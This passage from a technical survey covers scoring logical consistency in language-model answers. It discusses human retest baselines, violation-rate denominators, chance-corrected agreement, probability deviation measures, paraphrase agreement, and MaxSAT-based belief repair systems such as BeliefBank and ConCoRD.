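Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) made the best-known use of such a ratio in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. They recruited 1,052 American adults for a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer, followed by surveys, economic games and experiments. Two weeks later, the participants repeated everything except the interview. To simulate each participant, the researchers put the full interview transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person.

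The surveys included 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American society. The simulations matched the participants' first answers 68.85% of the time, and the participants matched them 81.25% of the time when retested, a ratio of 0.85. In a later version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 received each person's interview and their other survey answers. It matched 72.8% of the answers to 150 GSS questions, compared with 79.5% for the participants' own retest, a ratio of 0.92.

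These measure how well a model predicts a person's answers, not the model's own consistency, and a model's accuracy can exceed the person's retest consistency. Someone who gives the same answer to a yes/no question 89% of the time will match their own earlier answer only about 80% of the time. A model that always predicted their more common answer would be right 89% of the time, or 1.11 times the retest rate.

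Park and colleagues point out that accuracy has no equivalent of Spearman's correction, so they also report correlations. On GSS questions with ordered answers, the Claude simulations correlated with participants at 0.64. The participants' retest reliability was 0.76 and the simulations' reliability was about 0.98, so the corrected correlation is 0.64/√(0.76 × 0.98) ≈ 0.74, with nearly all of the correction due to the participants' lower reliability.

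The human baseline can change a lot depending on how the correlation is calculated. When Park and colleagues correlated each person's choices in five games with their own choices two weeks later, the average correlation was 0.90. When they took one game at a time and correlated choices across people, the average was 0.44. The first figure is high partly because most people choose larger numbers in some games than in others. A tester who wants to know whether differences between individuals persist needs the second figure.

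The two-week delay seems reasonable. For 108 of 131 shared questions, the participants were more consistent than the reliability estimated from GSS interviews two years apart, as one would expect if few people change their minds in two weeks. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.)

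### The same linked questions for people and GPT-5

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) directly compared the coherence of people's and GPT-5's answers in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They used 553 Americans' answers to 78 questions, asked shortly before the 2020 presidential election, about who would win certain states. They then asked GPT-5 the same questions 553 times, each time with one participant's age, gender, education and home state in the prompt.

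| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from 1: Trump wins a state / Biden wins it | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| Average distance from 1: the four possible outcomes in two states | 1.250 | 0.001 |
| "And" judgments above the probability of one of the parts | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgments below the probability of one of the parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |

The first row greatly overstates how coherent GPT-5 would be if each question were asked in a separate call. Each prompt included the previous seven questions and GPT-5's answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When GPT-5 gave Biden's chances in Ohio after Trump's, it could read its earlier answer and subtract it from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expected this memory window to have little influence, but they did not test other lengths.

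The human figure in that row may include a lot of noise. People with coherent beliefs would also miss by about 0.25 on average if their answers varied randomly with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. But noise around coherent answers can't explain the second row. The sum of four probabilities can fall short of 1 by at most 1, so an average distance of 1.25 means that many sums were far too high.

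This fits support theory, a psychological account of how people judge probability. As Li and colleagues summarise it, the theory predicts that people's probabilities for a claim and its complement sum to about 1, but those for three or more exhaustive options sum to more than 1. It also predicts that people give an event a higher probability when it is described as a list of its parts. Jev's probabilities for three or more options did sum to more than 1, but listing an event's parts didn't raise the probability Jev gave it. Qwen showed neither effect. Jev's totals above 1 are therefore not enough to conclude that it judges probabilities as people do.

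The conjunction and disjunction results are more informative about GPT-5, since it could no longer see all the relevant earlier answers. It still made errors, and its two error rates were almost identical. Across the simulated participants they correlated at 0.97, compared with 0.03 for people. Imannezhad and colleagues interpret this as a match with an early quantum model of human judgment, though they concede that the low error rates may have produced the correlation. Ordinary probability theory offers a simpler explanation. The addition rule from the table of relations can be rearranged as

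p(A and B) − p(A) = p(B) − p(A or B)

The addition rule states that p(A) + p(B) = p(A and B) + p(A or B). If a model follows this rule but makes a conjunction error, giving p(A and B) a higher value than p(A), it will also make a disjunction error of the same size, giving p(A or B) a lower value than p(B).

GPT-5 answered after the election result was public, which might have made it easier to be coherent. But when the researchers asked about the 2028 election instead, the conjunction errors fell further, to 12.9%.

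Other studies compare how people and models use probabilities without testing a logical rule. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) compared the percentages that people and models associate with opposite words. If "unlikely" means 20% on average and "likely" means 80%, the pair is symmetric. Models were consistently closer to symmetry than people, but a person can use "likely" for 70% and "unlikely" for 20% without contradicting themselves. *Humans and LLMs diverge on probabilistic inferences* (2026) asked 25 to 30 people to rate each of 210 uncertain conclusions, and found that eight reasoning models consistently failed to reproduce the spread of human answers.

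### Response biases in models

Testers can't correct for acquiescence in language models by subtracting a typical human value. Humans tend to agree with survey questions, but models don't consistently share that bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested more than 37,975 question variations, many in survey style ("do you agree", "don't you agree"), and found that models leaned towards no in English. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that the direction of the bias depends on the model, with some strongly favouring yes and others no. For Qwen, it also depended on the readout.

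The same paper describes an earlier comparison by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024), who gave nine models 2,578 question pairs designed around known human biases. The models generally did not show the human patterns. Training with human feedback made them less sensitive to changes that bias people, but more sensitive to changes that shouldn't matter. A model can pass a test of human survey biases and still be unreliable when someone rewords a question in a way that would hardly affect a person.

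Models' answers also depend on the order of the options. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a test of 43 models on American census questions that found this effect, and also found that models spread their answers more evenly over the options than people did. To control for order, *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave models the same short scenarios as human respondents, but ran each rating scale twice, keeping the numbers and reversing their labels. It found that models without instruction training gave far more invalid answers than models with it, while less than 1% of people's answers were invalid. Dropping invalid answers can therefore change a model's score much more than the human score.

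### Memory, change and populations

People can remember their earlier answers, but a model in a separate call has no access to its own. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) therefore notes that the axioms of probability alone don't require answers from separate calls to agree. Under its approach, testers have to show that the answers agree before interpreting them as states that don't depend on wording. The missing memory doesn't excuse a contradiction, but it makes separate calls a harder test of consistency than a questionnaire completed in one sitting.

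Retests give a cleaner measure of noise in models than in people. Survey researchers have to wait two weeks for people to forget their earlier answers, and by then some people have changed their minds. A model with fixed weights and a fixed prompt doesn't change between calls, so its retest measures only repeat noise, provided the service stays the same.

A human survey samples many people, while a model is a single system, and giving it many personas doesn't fully make up for the difference. In the GPT-5 study, the demographic details had little measurable effect, so the 553 runs were closer to repeated answers from one respondent than to a sample of 553 people. The narrow spread of GPT-5's scores therefore measures how repeatable they are on this questionnaire, not how much models differ.

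Comparing a model with the most common human answers is also risky, because consistent people can have an inconsistent majority:

| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All three people are consistent, but most of them accept A, most accept B, and most reject "A and B". A model that had learned the most common answer to each question would give the same inconsistent answers. The tester should therefore score each person and then average the scores to get the human score, as Imannezhad and colleagues did.

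Simulated people are cheaper to survey than real people, but they set the wrong standard for a human baseline because their opinions follow from one another more predictably. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average correlation between two survey answers was 0.12. It was 0.21 among simulations given full interviews and survey answers, and 0.36 among those given only demographic details.

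### A human standard or a logical one

The main objection to a human standard is that human error doesn't change what logic requires. A model that made conjunction errors in 50% of its judgments would do better than the people in the election study, but its probabilities would still be incoherent half the time. The study also doesn't show the best that humans can do, because people gave first impressions to 78 similar questions, and most of them could presumably have made two numbers sum to 100 if they'd had time and a calculator.

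One reason to collect human answers is that they help test the questions. If attentive people who know the subject often break a constraint, the tester should check whether the constraint is valid and the question is clear before blaming the model. Human answers also show how much noise the response format produces, for example when people place a probability on a slider. Where no rule of logic applies, as with changes in taste or political opinion from week to week, how much people change may be the best standard available.

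Human scores matter most when someone is deciding whether a model should replace people. The model then has to be compared with the people who would otherwise do the work, under their normal conditions. For example, software that reads X-rays should be compared with radiologists, because comparing it with a general survey sample would make it look better than it is.

Whether GPT-5's lower error rates are an advantage depends on the goal. They help someone who wants coherent forecasts, but they are a defect for someone who wants to simulate voters, because the model was prompted to answer as particular people and didn't reproduce their mistakes.

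In a test of logical constraints, the target should be zero violations after correcting for noise and judge error, regardless of how people score. Researchers should report the human rate separately, next to the model's rate, and state the delay between test and retest, the question wording and the kind of people surveyed. A ratio of the two rates leaves out information that readers need to interpret either one.

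## Scoring one relation at a time

If a model has some violations, the same answers can look nearly perfect or quite bad depending on the formula the tester uses. A model with no violations looks good under almost any formula.

### The denominator

Suppose a tester asks about 1,000 implications of the form "if A, then B". The model answers yes to A in 300 of them, and in 30 of those it answers no to B. It violates 3% of all the implications, but 10% of the 300 that applied.

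The model satisfied the other 700 **vacuously**, because an implication can't be violated when its condition is false. These passes aren't evidence that the model draws the inference. If the tester added 1,000 implications whose conditions the model rejects, the first rate would fall to 1.5% and the second would stay at 10%.

Researchers have used the second rate since early work on natural language inference. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018) tested the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. A classifier called DAM labelled 171,728 of 549,367 sentence pairs as contradictions. When the researchers swapped the sentences, it no longer labelled 28,680 of those pairs as contradictions. That is 16.7% of the applicable pairs but only 5.2% of all pairs.

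Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, call the two versions the global and the conditional violation rate. They warn that a model can lower its global rate by making the condition true less often, and this seems to have happened in their own results. When they finetuned a BERT classifier a second time on a small set of labels, its global rate for the same symmetry rule fell from 25.3% to 22.1%, but its conditional rate rose from 62.4% to 67.1%. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate shows that the rule applied to about 41% of the pairs before and 33% after, because the classifier predicted fewer contradictions.

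A model can also lower the conditional rate by accepting A only when it assigns high confidence to B. If it answers no to everything, no implication applies, and the tester should report the rate as undefined rather than zero. The safest report gives all three counts: 30 violations, 300 applicable implications and 1,000 tested.

For rules that work in both directions, "applicable" cases can be counted as sentence pairs or as labels. Suppose 100 pairs get the label "contradiction" in at least one order, and 60 of them get it in only one. The violation rate is 60% if we count pairs. If we count labels, it is 60/140, or about 43%, because the 40 consistent pairs have two contradiction labels each. Li, Gupta and colleagues give a formula based on pairs, but they describe the resulting 60% as the chance that BERT changes its label when the sentences are swapped. If their figures follow the formula,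 that chance is about 43%.

Mutual exclusion reverses the effect. *BeliefBank* scores consistency as 1 minus the conditional rate and expresses "nothing is both a dog and a bird" as two rules, one starting from each animal. If a model accepts both labels in one pair and only one label in each of nine others, it contradicts itself on 10% of the pairs but violates 2 of the 11 applicable rules, or 18%.

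### Scoring an implication from the other end

"If A, then B" is equivalent to its **contrapositive**, "if not B, then not A", and answering yes to A and no to B violates both. But the two forms can have different violation rates, because the first applies only when the model accepts A and the second only when it rejects B. In the first example, the 30 violations were 10% of the cases where the model accepted A. If the model rejected B only 50 times in total, the same 30 violations were 60% of those cases.

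*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) reports a gap of this kind in small models finetuned to classify claims as true or false. The models judged pairs of claims such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain". When they correctly accepted the first claim, they judged the second correctly 85.6% of the time. When they misjudged the second claim, they rejected the first, as the contrapositive requires, only 16.5% of the time.

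These results could describe the same violations, even though they look contradictory. For every 1,000 first claims that a model accepted, it misjudged 144 of the second claims. If it also misjudged the second claim in 28 cases where it rejected the first, the contrapositive would apply 172 times and fail 144 times (84%). A model that rejected 16.5% of first claims at random would also score 16.5% on the contrapositive. The low score may therefore reflect how rarely the models rejected a first claim. A tester who reports only one direction should say which one.

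### Separate rates for separate relations

A model that outputs "yes" for every question passes every implication and fails every negation pair, so its overall violation rate equals the share of negation pairs in the test. The rate is 10% with 900 implications and 100 negation pairs, and 50% with 500 of each.

The mix of rules also affects scores in published tests. The 2,612 rules in *BeliefBank* consist of 1,836 implications and 776 mutual exclusion rules. A model that answered yes to everything would satisfy all the implications and violate all the mutual exclusion rules, for a consistency of 70%.

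DAM's results show the same problem in a real model. DAM broke the rule that a sentence entails itself only 0.09% of the time, but it broke three other rules between 5.9% and 16.7% of the time. Pooling all the checks gives a rate of 4.3%, because two thirds of them test the first rule. Averaging the four rates gives 9.8%. Neither number shows that DAM is often inconsistent about contradictions, so testers should report a separate rate and denominator for each relation type.

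### Agreement by chance

A model that answers yes/no questions at random will agree with itself half the time. With five options it will agree a fifth of the time. To put such tests on one scale, testers use

adjusted agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1, chance agreement scores 0, and anything worse than chance is negative. Observed agreement of 60% becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.2 on a yes/no test but (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 with five options. The correction also widens the error bars. On a yes/no test it doubles them, so 60% ± 5 points becomes 0.2 ± 0.1.

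The chance level must also use the same denominator as the score. Random yes/no answers violate half of the applicable implications but only a quarter of all implications.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* applies this correction to 12 tests. In each, a model writes something with a stated property and then judges, in a separate call, whether its own text has that property. The researchers set the chance level from the answer format, at 1/2 for yes/no judgments and at 1/4 and 1/5 for two multiple-choice tests.

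This assumes that a model that is guessing picks every option equally often. Suppose it says yes 90% of the time regardless of the question. Its answers to two paraphrases will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), for an adjusted score of 0.64. But it will pass only 18% of negation pairs, for a score of −0.64. The same bias toward yes makes the model look fairly consistent on one test and very inconsistent on the other.

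Cohen's kappa, which calculates the chance level from the model's actual answers, is 0 in both cases. But kappa can be too low. If 90% of the claims in a test are true, a well-informed model should say yes to 90% of them, and kappa will count most of its agreement as chance. Testers can avoid this by including the negation of every claim, so that exactly half the claims are true.

Kappa doesn't help with tests in which the consistent answer is always yes. This applies to most of the tests about examples and attributes in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*. Even when the model has deliberately written an invalid example, it is asked whether the example is invalid, so the consistent answer is still yes. A model that agrees with everything would get a perfect score, and the paper acknowledges that separating this tendency from consistency needs more work. One remedy is to ask the same question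 about texts for which the consistent answer is no. If a model calls 90% of the examples it wrote to be valid "valid", but also 85% of those it wrote to be invalid, only the 5-point difference is evidence that it applies the concept consistently.

### Four measures for a negation pair

With probabilities, the tester can also measure the size of a violation. Let s be the probability the model gives to a claim and n the probability it gives to the negation. The **signed deviation** is s + n − 1, and the **absolute deviation** is the same number without its sign. The tester can report the share of pairs whose absolute deviation is above a threshold such as 0.1. The **same-side rate** is the share of pairs in which s and n are both above 0.5 or both below it.

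| s | n | Signed deviation | Absolute deviation | Above 0.1? | Same side? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.30 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.35 | +0.30 | 0.30 | Yes | No |
| 0.52 | 0.51 | +0.03 | 0.03 | No | Yes |

The average signed deviation shows whether a model leans towards yes or no, but opposite errors cancel, as in the first two rows. The average absolute deviation shows how large a typical violation is. The same-side rate is useful when software acts on any probability above 0.5. Such software would accept both a claim and its negation in the last row, where the probabilities are almost coherent, but not in the third row, where they are far from coherent.

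If the software's threshold for acting is 0.8 instead, the tester should count the pairs in which both probabilities exceed 0.8. Two probabilities below 0.8 are not a concern, since they can be coherent, as 0.6 and 0.4 are.

The choice of measure can change which model looks better. When Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, Qwen's stated probabilities had nearly twice Jev's average absolute deviation. But only 11.9% of Qwen's pairs deviated by more than 0.1, compared with 19.0% of Jev's. Qwen's violations were rarer but much larger. The average alone doesn't show this difference, so testers should also report the share of pairs above a threshold and choose that threshold before seeing the results.

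For an implication, the graded violation is

max(0, p(A) − p(B))

*Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* uses this measure to search for sentences that badly violate a rule. If a model gives 0.9 to "it is a bird" and 0.6 to "it is an animal", the violation is 0.3. If it gives only 0.1 to "it is a bird", the violation can't exceed 0.1. This is another case of vacuous satisfaction, so an average over many implications with improbable conditions will be close to zero for almost any model.

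Many errors that would violate a negation pair also don't violate an implication. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. "It is the first label" implies "it is not the second", and the coherent probabilities of these statements are 0.5 and 0.7. The model can understate the 0.7 by up to 0.2, or overstate it by any amount, without violating the implication. Li and colleagues report an average violation of 0.013 for Jev's implications and 0.064 for its negation pairs, but this difference doesn't show that Jev handles implications better, because implications allow more error.

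### Confident answers leave less room

A model can get a lower absolute deviation by being more confident. Suppose a readout shifts every answer towards yes by 0.5 on the log-odds scale, where a probability p becomes logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). If the model is undecided, its coherent probabilities of 0.50 and 0.50 both become 0.62, and the deviation is 0.245. If it is confident, 0.95 and 0.05 become 0.97 and 0.08, and the deviation is only 0.049. The confident model appears five times as coherent, even though the readout has the same fault in both cases.

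(Confidence protects a model only if its answers are on opposite sides. A model that gives 0.99 to both a claim and its negation has a deviation of 0.98.)

One remedy is to compare two models only where they are similarly confident. Li and colleagues kept the 253 of 480 negation pairs in which Jev and Qwen's first-token readout assigned the claim probabilities within 0.10 of each other. Jev's deviation fell from 0.064 to 0.028 and Qwen's from 0.293 to 0.257, so the gap stayed at 0.229.

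Matching discards data, here almost half of the pairs, and the result holds only for questions on which the models roughly agree. It also selects pairs by s, which is part of the deviation, so noise in s can distort the comparison. Li and colleagues also matched pairs on the probability that each model gave the label in a separate multiple-choice question, which avoids this problem. This kept 316 pairs, and the gap was almost the same, at 0.220.

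The other remedy is to measure the violation in log-odds, as |logit(s) + logit(n)|. This is 0 for a coherent pair and exactly 1 for both the undecided and the confident pair in the example above. It uses all the data, but it gives enormous weight to small differences near 0 and 1:

| s | n | Absolute deviation | Log-odds violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.65 |

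For most decisions the first pair is worse, because the model accepts both the claim and its negation. In the second pair, the model puts the probability that the claim is false at 1% in one answer and 5% in the other. This difference hardly matters to someone whose decision depends only on whether that probability is above 50%, but it matters a great deal to an insurer.

Log-odds are also infinite at 0 and 1, so testers have to limit extreme probabilities, and the limits they choose affect the result. The gap between Jev and Qwen was 1.74 when Li and colleagues limited probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, and 1.24 when they used 0.05 and 0.95. In the first case, 18.1% of Qwen's answers were at one of the limits, compared with 0.5% of Jev's, so the choice of limits mostly affected Qwen.

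Matching is the better check when comparing two models, as Li and colleagues also conclude. Log-odds are more useful for testing whether one model is really more coherent where it is confident. Jev's average deviation fell about eightfold, from 0.142 on its least confident pairs to 0.018 on its most confident ones. In log-odds, it fell less than threefold, from 0.64 to 0.24. Much of the apparent improvement, but not all, was therefore due to probabilities near 0 or 1 leaving less room for deviation.

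### Groups of paraphrases

When a tester asks a question in more than two wordings, there are several ways to summarise how well the answers agree. **Pairwise agreement** is the share of pairs of answers that match. **Modal agreement** is the share of answers that match the most common one. **All-or-nothing agreement** is 1 if every answer is the same and 0 otherwise. **Entropy** measures how widely the answers are spread:

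H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of answers of type i. It is 0 bits if all the answers are the same and 1 bit if two answers are equally common.

Five answers form ten pairs. If four of the answers are the same and one differs, six pairs match.

| Split of five answers | Pairwise | Modal | All-or-nothing | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | 60% | 80% | 0 | 0.72 bits |
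| 3–2 | 40% | 60% | 0 | 0.97 bits |
| 3–1–1 | 30% | 60% | 0 | 1.37 bits |

Pairwise agreement estimates how often two users who phrase a question differently will get the same answer. Modal agreement measures how often the model gives its most common answer. All-or-nothing agreement suits cases where one deviation is a failure, such as when a company must give every customer the same refund information. Entropy is most useful when a question has many possible answers, because it distinguishes a model that alternates between two answers from one that gives a new answer each time. Modal agreement can't distinguish the last two rows.

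These scores have very different chance levels. Five coin tosses give an average pairwise agreement of 0.50, a modal agreement of 0.69 and an all-or-nothing agreement of 0.06. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* ran 200 test cases five times each, scored every run as consistent or not, and reported a modal agreement of 0.923. Adjusted for a chance level of 0.69, that is about 0.75, which is good but less impressive than 0.923 suggests.

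All-or-nothing scores also depend on the number of wordings, so they are comparable only between groups of the same size. If a model independently says yes to each wording with a probability of 90%, its expected all-or-nothing agreement is 82% with two wordings, 59% with five and 35% with ten. Its expected pairwise agreement is 82% for a group of any size. However, the tester should average pairwise scores within each group before averaging across groups. Otherwise, a question with ten wordings (45 pairs) will count 4.5 times as much as one with five (10 pairs).

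Srikanth and colleagues use a version of pairwise agreement that compares whether answers are correct. Their score, P_C, is the probability that a model is right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both. If θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, then

P_C = average of θ² + (1 − θ)²

Models with 80% accuracy can have very different P_C scores. If a model gets every paraphrase right for four problems in five and every paraphrase wrong for the rest, P_C is 1. If it gets 80% of the paraphrases right for every problem, P_C is 0.68.

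For the 4–1 split in the table, the formula for P_C gives 68%, but only 60% of the pairs of different paraphrases agree. The formula also pairs each paraphrase with itself, which makes the model look more consistent than it is. The difference is negligible when there are many paraphrases per problem, but with only five, the tester should count only pairs of different paraphrases.

P_C also has a minimum that depends on accuracy. The minimum is 0.68 for a model that is right 80% of the time and 0.905 for one that is right 95% of the time, so the more accurate model may score higher even if paraphrasing affects it just as much. Srikanth and colleagues also report the share of the variance in correctness due to paraphrasing, which is 0% in the first of the two earlier cases and 100% in the second. One minus this share equals P_C adjusted for chance, with the minimum as the chance level. Calculating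 the minimum requires an answer key, but a tester without one can still use pairwise agreement between the answers.

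## Scoring a whole set of beliefs

Suppose a model says that Ann is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Carl, and that Carl is older than Ann. Any two of these answers can be true together, but all three can't. A judge that compares the answers two at a time will find no contradiction, and the model's violation rate will be zero.

A tester with a transitivity rule for these three people will catch the error, but circles can be longer. If the model has compared every pair of people, checking all groups of three is enough, because any longer circle then includes three people who form a circle themselves. If some pairs haven't been compared, checking groups of three can miss a longer circle. For example, if the model places each of twenty people above the next and the last above the first, the twenty answers are inconsistent together, but any nineteen of them are consistent.

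A model's answers can also contradict each other when no ordering is involved. In *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022) give the example of Macaw, a question-answering model. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet.

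### Set-level scores

The crudest score records only whether all the answers can be true together. A more informative one counts the **minimal conflicts**, which *On the measure of conflicts* (2014) defines as inconsistent sets that become consistent if any one member is removed. The three answers about ages form one minimal conflict. A third score is the smallest number of answers that would have to change to make the whole set consistent.

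| Answers | Consistent? | Minimal conflicts | Fewest changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three comparisons in a circle | No | 1 | 1 |
| One answer that contradicts ten others, which agree with each other | No | 10 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated contradictory pairs | No | 10 | 10 |
| Yes to eleven different cities as one person's birthplace | No | 55 | 10 |

Counting minimal conflicts exaggerates the effect of a single bad answer, as in the second row. The count also grows quickly when many answers exclude each other, as in the last row.

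The smallest number of changes needed to make the answers consistent is a more useful score. If the constraints are valid, the true answers are consistent, so the model must have made at least that many errors. The answers in the second row contain at least one error, and those in the third row contain at least ten. The score doesn't show that the model is irrational, because the preface paradox suggests that inconsistent beliefs can still be rational.

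Logicians have proposed many other measures. *Inconsistency Measures for Relational Databases* (2019) compares ten and reports that no two give the same result for every set of statements. Their names can be confusing. A "hitting set" is a set of answers that includes at least one from every minimal conflict, and the smallest one gives the fewest changes. But the "hitting set inconsistency measure" in *Comparison of SAT-based and ASP-based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement* (2023) is the smallest number of possible worlds needed to make every statement true in at least one of them, minus one. For the ten contradictory pairs, it is 1 because two worlds are enough.

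### How weights decide which belief is blamed

Counting changes treats all answers as equally easy to give up. The weighted version charges more for changing a confident answer, and it also lets a constraint be broken at a price. In a **belief graph**, the nodes are claims with the model's answers and the links are constraints between them. If the model's confidence in answer i is cᵢ and the weight of link j is wⱼ, the cost of a revised set of answers is

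cost = sum of cᵢ over the changed answers + sum of wⱼ over the broken links

The score is the lowest total penalty of any revision, and finding that revision is a **weighted MaxSAT** (maximum satisfiability) problem. If each changed answer has a penalty of 1 and no link may be broken, the score is the smallest number of answers that must change.

*BeliefBank* describes a model that accepted that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose its confidence was 0.7 for plant, 0.9 for tree and 0.8 for vertebrate (these numbers are invented). One link, with a weight of 1.0, encodes the rule that nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate. Another, with a weight of 0.6, encodes the rule that every tree is a plant.

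| Claims rejected | Changed answers | Broken links | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vertebrate | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Plant | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Plant and tree | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |

The other four combinations have penalties of at least 1.7, so the revision with the lowest penalty rejects "vertebrate", although the model was more confident of that than of "plant". Without the belief about trees, rejecting "plant" would have a penalty of only 0.7, and the solver would label a pine a vertebrate. The same would happen if the link between tree and plant had a weight below 0.1. If the link between plant and vertebrate had a weight below 0.8, leaving the contradiction in place would have the lowest penalty.

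### BeliefBank and ConCoRD

*BeliefBank* turns general facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, into rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", with false ones filtered out by hand. It treats neighbouring categories in a taxonomy, such as dog and bird, as mutually exclusive. It also adds weaker rules in the opposite direction, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog, a cat or another listed animal with a tail", because otherwise a solver could satisfy every rule by rejecting every claim.

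They applied the rules to 85 animals and plants, which gave 12,525 labelled claims. Macaw answered yes or no to each, with a confidence score, and a solver called Z3 found the revision with the lowest total penalty. They also tried feedback, showing the model three related earlier answers before asking a new question. The table shows the results after all the questions. F1 combines the share of true claims that the system accepted with the share of accepted claims that were true.

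| | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw's own answers | 69.3% | 72.5% |
| With feedback | 79.5% | 81.0% |
| With the solver | 85.8% | 96.0% |
| With both | 86.6% | 97.0% |

The gain in accuracy is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. Macaw accepted about 98% of the true claims, though only about 54% of the claims it accepted were true. It accepted, for example, that a poodle is a bathroom. Nearly all its errors were false claims it had accepted, and rules stating that two claims can't both be true will catch many of these. The researchers labelled only some of the claims by hand and derived the other labels from the rules. The solver then changed the answers to fit those same rules, so part of the gain came from the design of the test.

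The solver also made new mistakes. Macaw correctly labeled "a rat is a cat" as false, but the solver changed the label to true. Rats catch mice and have tails, and several weak links like these together outweighed a strong one.

Writing rules by hand is slow, so Mitchell and colleagues had an NLI classifier infer the links. Their system, ConCoRD, turns each question and answer into a statement and runs the classifier on pairs of statements. It discards links below a confidence threshold and passes the rest to RC2, a MaxSAT solver. For open questions, the solver can choose among several of the model's candidate answers. If the model names Tbilisi as the capital of both Georgia and Afghanistan, the solver can switch to the model's second choice for Afghanistan, Kabul.

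ConCoRD uses logarithmic penalties: ln(p/(1 − p)) for rejecting a claim to which the model gives probability p, and −ln(1 − q) for breaking a link to which the classifier gives probability q. A separate setting scales both penalties to balance trust in the model against trust in the links. The logarithmic scale makes it much harder for several weak links to outweigh a near-certain one. Three links of 0.4 would outweigh one of 0.99 if the penalties were the probabilities themselves, but in ConCoRD their penalties total 1.5, compared with 4.6 for the single link.

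On the *BeliefBank* questions, ConCoRD raised the F1 of the smaller of two Macaw models from 83.1% to 91.4% and its consistency from 83.5% to 92.0%. When Mitchell and colleagues gave the solver the hand-collected rules instead, consistency was slightly higher, at 93.4%, but F1 was lower, at 86.2%. They suggest that inferring and filtering links may work better than rigidly following rules, some of which have exceptions.

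### Repairing answers or scoring them

The researchers designed both systems to improve answers, so a tester who wants to measure a model has to use them differently. The 96% in the table above is for Macaw combined with a solver set up to enforce the rules, and it shows that the solver worked. To score Macaw itself, the tester leaves its answers as they are and reports how much the solver would have to change to make them consistent.

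For scoring, it is also better to fix the link weights in advance or to report the unweighted number of changes. *BeliefBank* used two link weights, one for the ordinary rules and one for the weaker reversed ones, and chose the values that gave the highest F1 on 1,072 labelled facts. That is a sensible way to tune a repair system, but a score that uses these weights depends on an answer key, and weights that suit one model's errors may not suit another's.

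A score depends only on the size of the smallest change that makes the answers consistent, while a repair also has to choose which answers to change. The score is therefore more trustworthy than the repair's choice of which answers are wrong. For example, reversing any one of the three answers about Ann, Ben and Carl restores consistency, so the smallest change is clearly one reversal, but nothing in the answers shows which one is wrong.

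Huntsman and Thomas (2025), in *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference*, give a larger example with nine claims about Dutch cities. They link claims that support or oppose each other and look for the split into two groups that best fits the links. Four splits tie for the best score, and all four separate "Amsterdam is the capital" from "Parliament is in The Hague", although both are true. A split that keeps them together scores almost as well, and Huntsman and Thomas point out that such a split can become the best one if the links change slightly.

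### Reversed comparisons

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, scored models by the fewest changes that would make their answers consistent. They asked 12 models to compare dates or locations within sets of 20 to 51 items, such as which of two people was born first. Each answer becomes an arrow from the earlier item to the later one. If the answers are consistent, the items can be ordered so that every arrow points forward, but if some arrows form a circle, at least one will point backward in any order.

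They asked about each pair in both directions, so N items give N(N − 1) answers. The score is

(number of backward arrows) / (N(N − 1)/2)

The denominator is half the number of answers, because no set needs more changes than that. If an order makes more than half of the arrows point backward, reversing it leaves fewer than half pointing backward. For 20 items there are 380 answers, so the denominator is 190 and a score of 3.7% means 7 backward arrows.

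| Model | Books and films | Ancient figures | Recent figures | US cities, east–west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.7% | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2% | 13.7% | 1.1% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 14.7% | 14.7% | 3.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.9% | 25.9% | 27.0% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.0% | 67.4% | 64.2% | 62.6% |

No model was consistent on every set, though three made no errors of this kind on the east–west order of the cities. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

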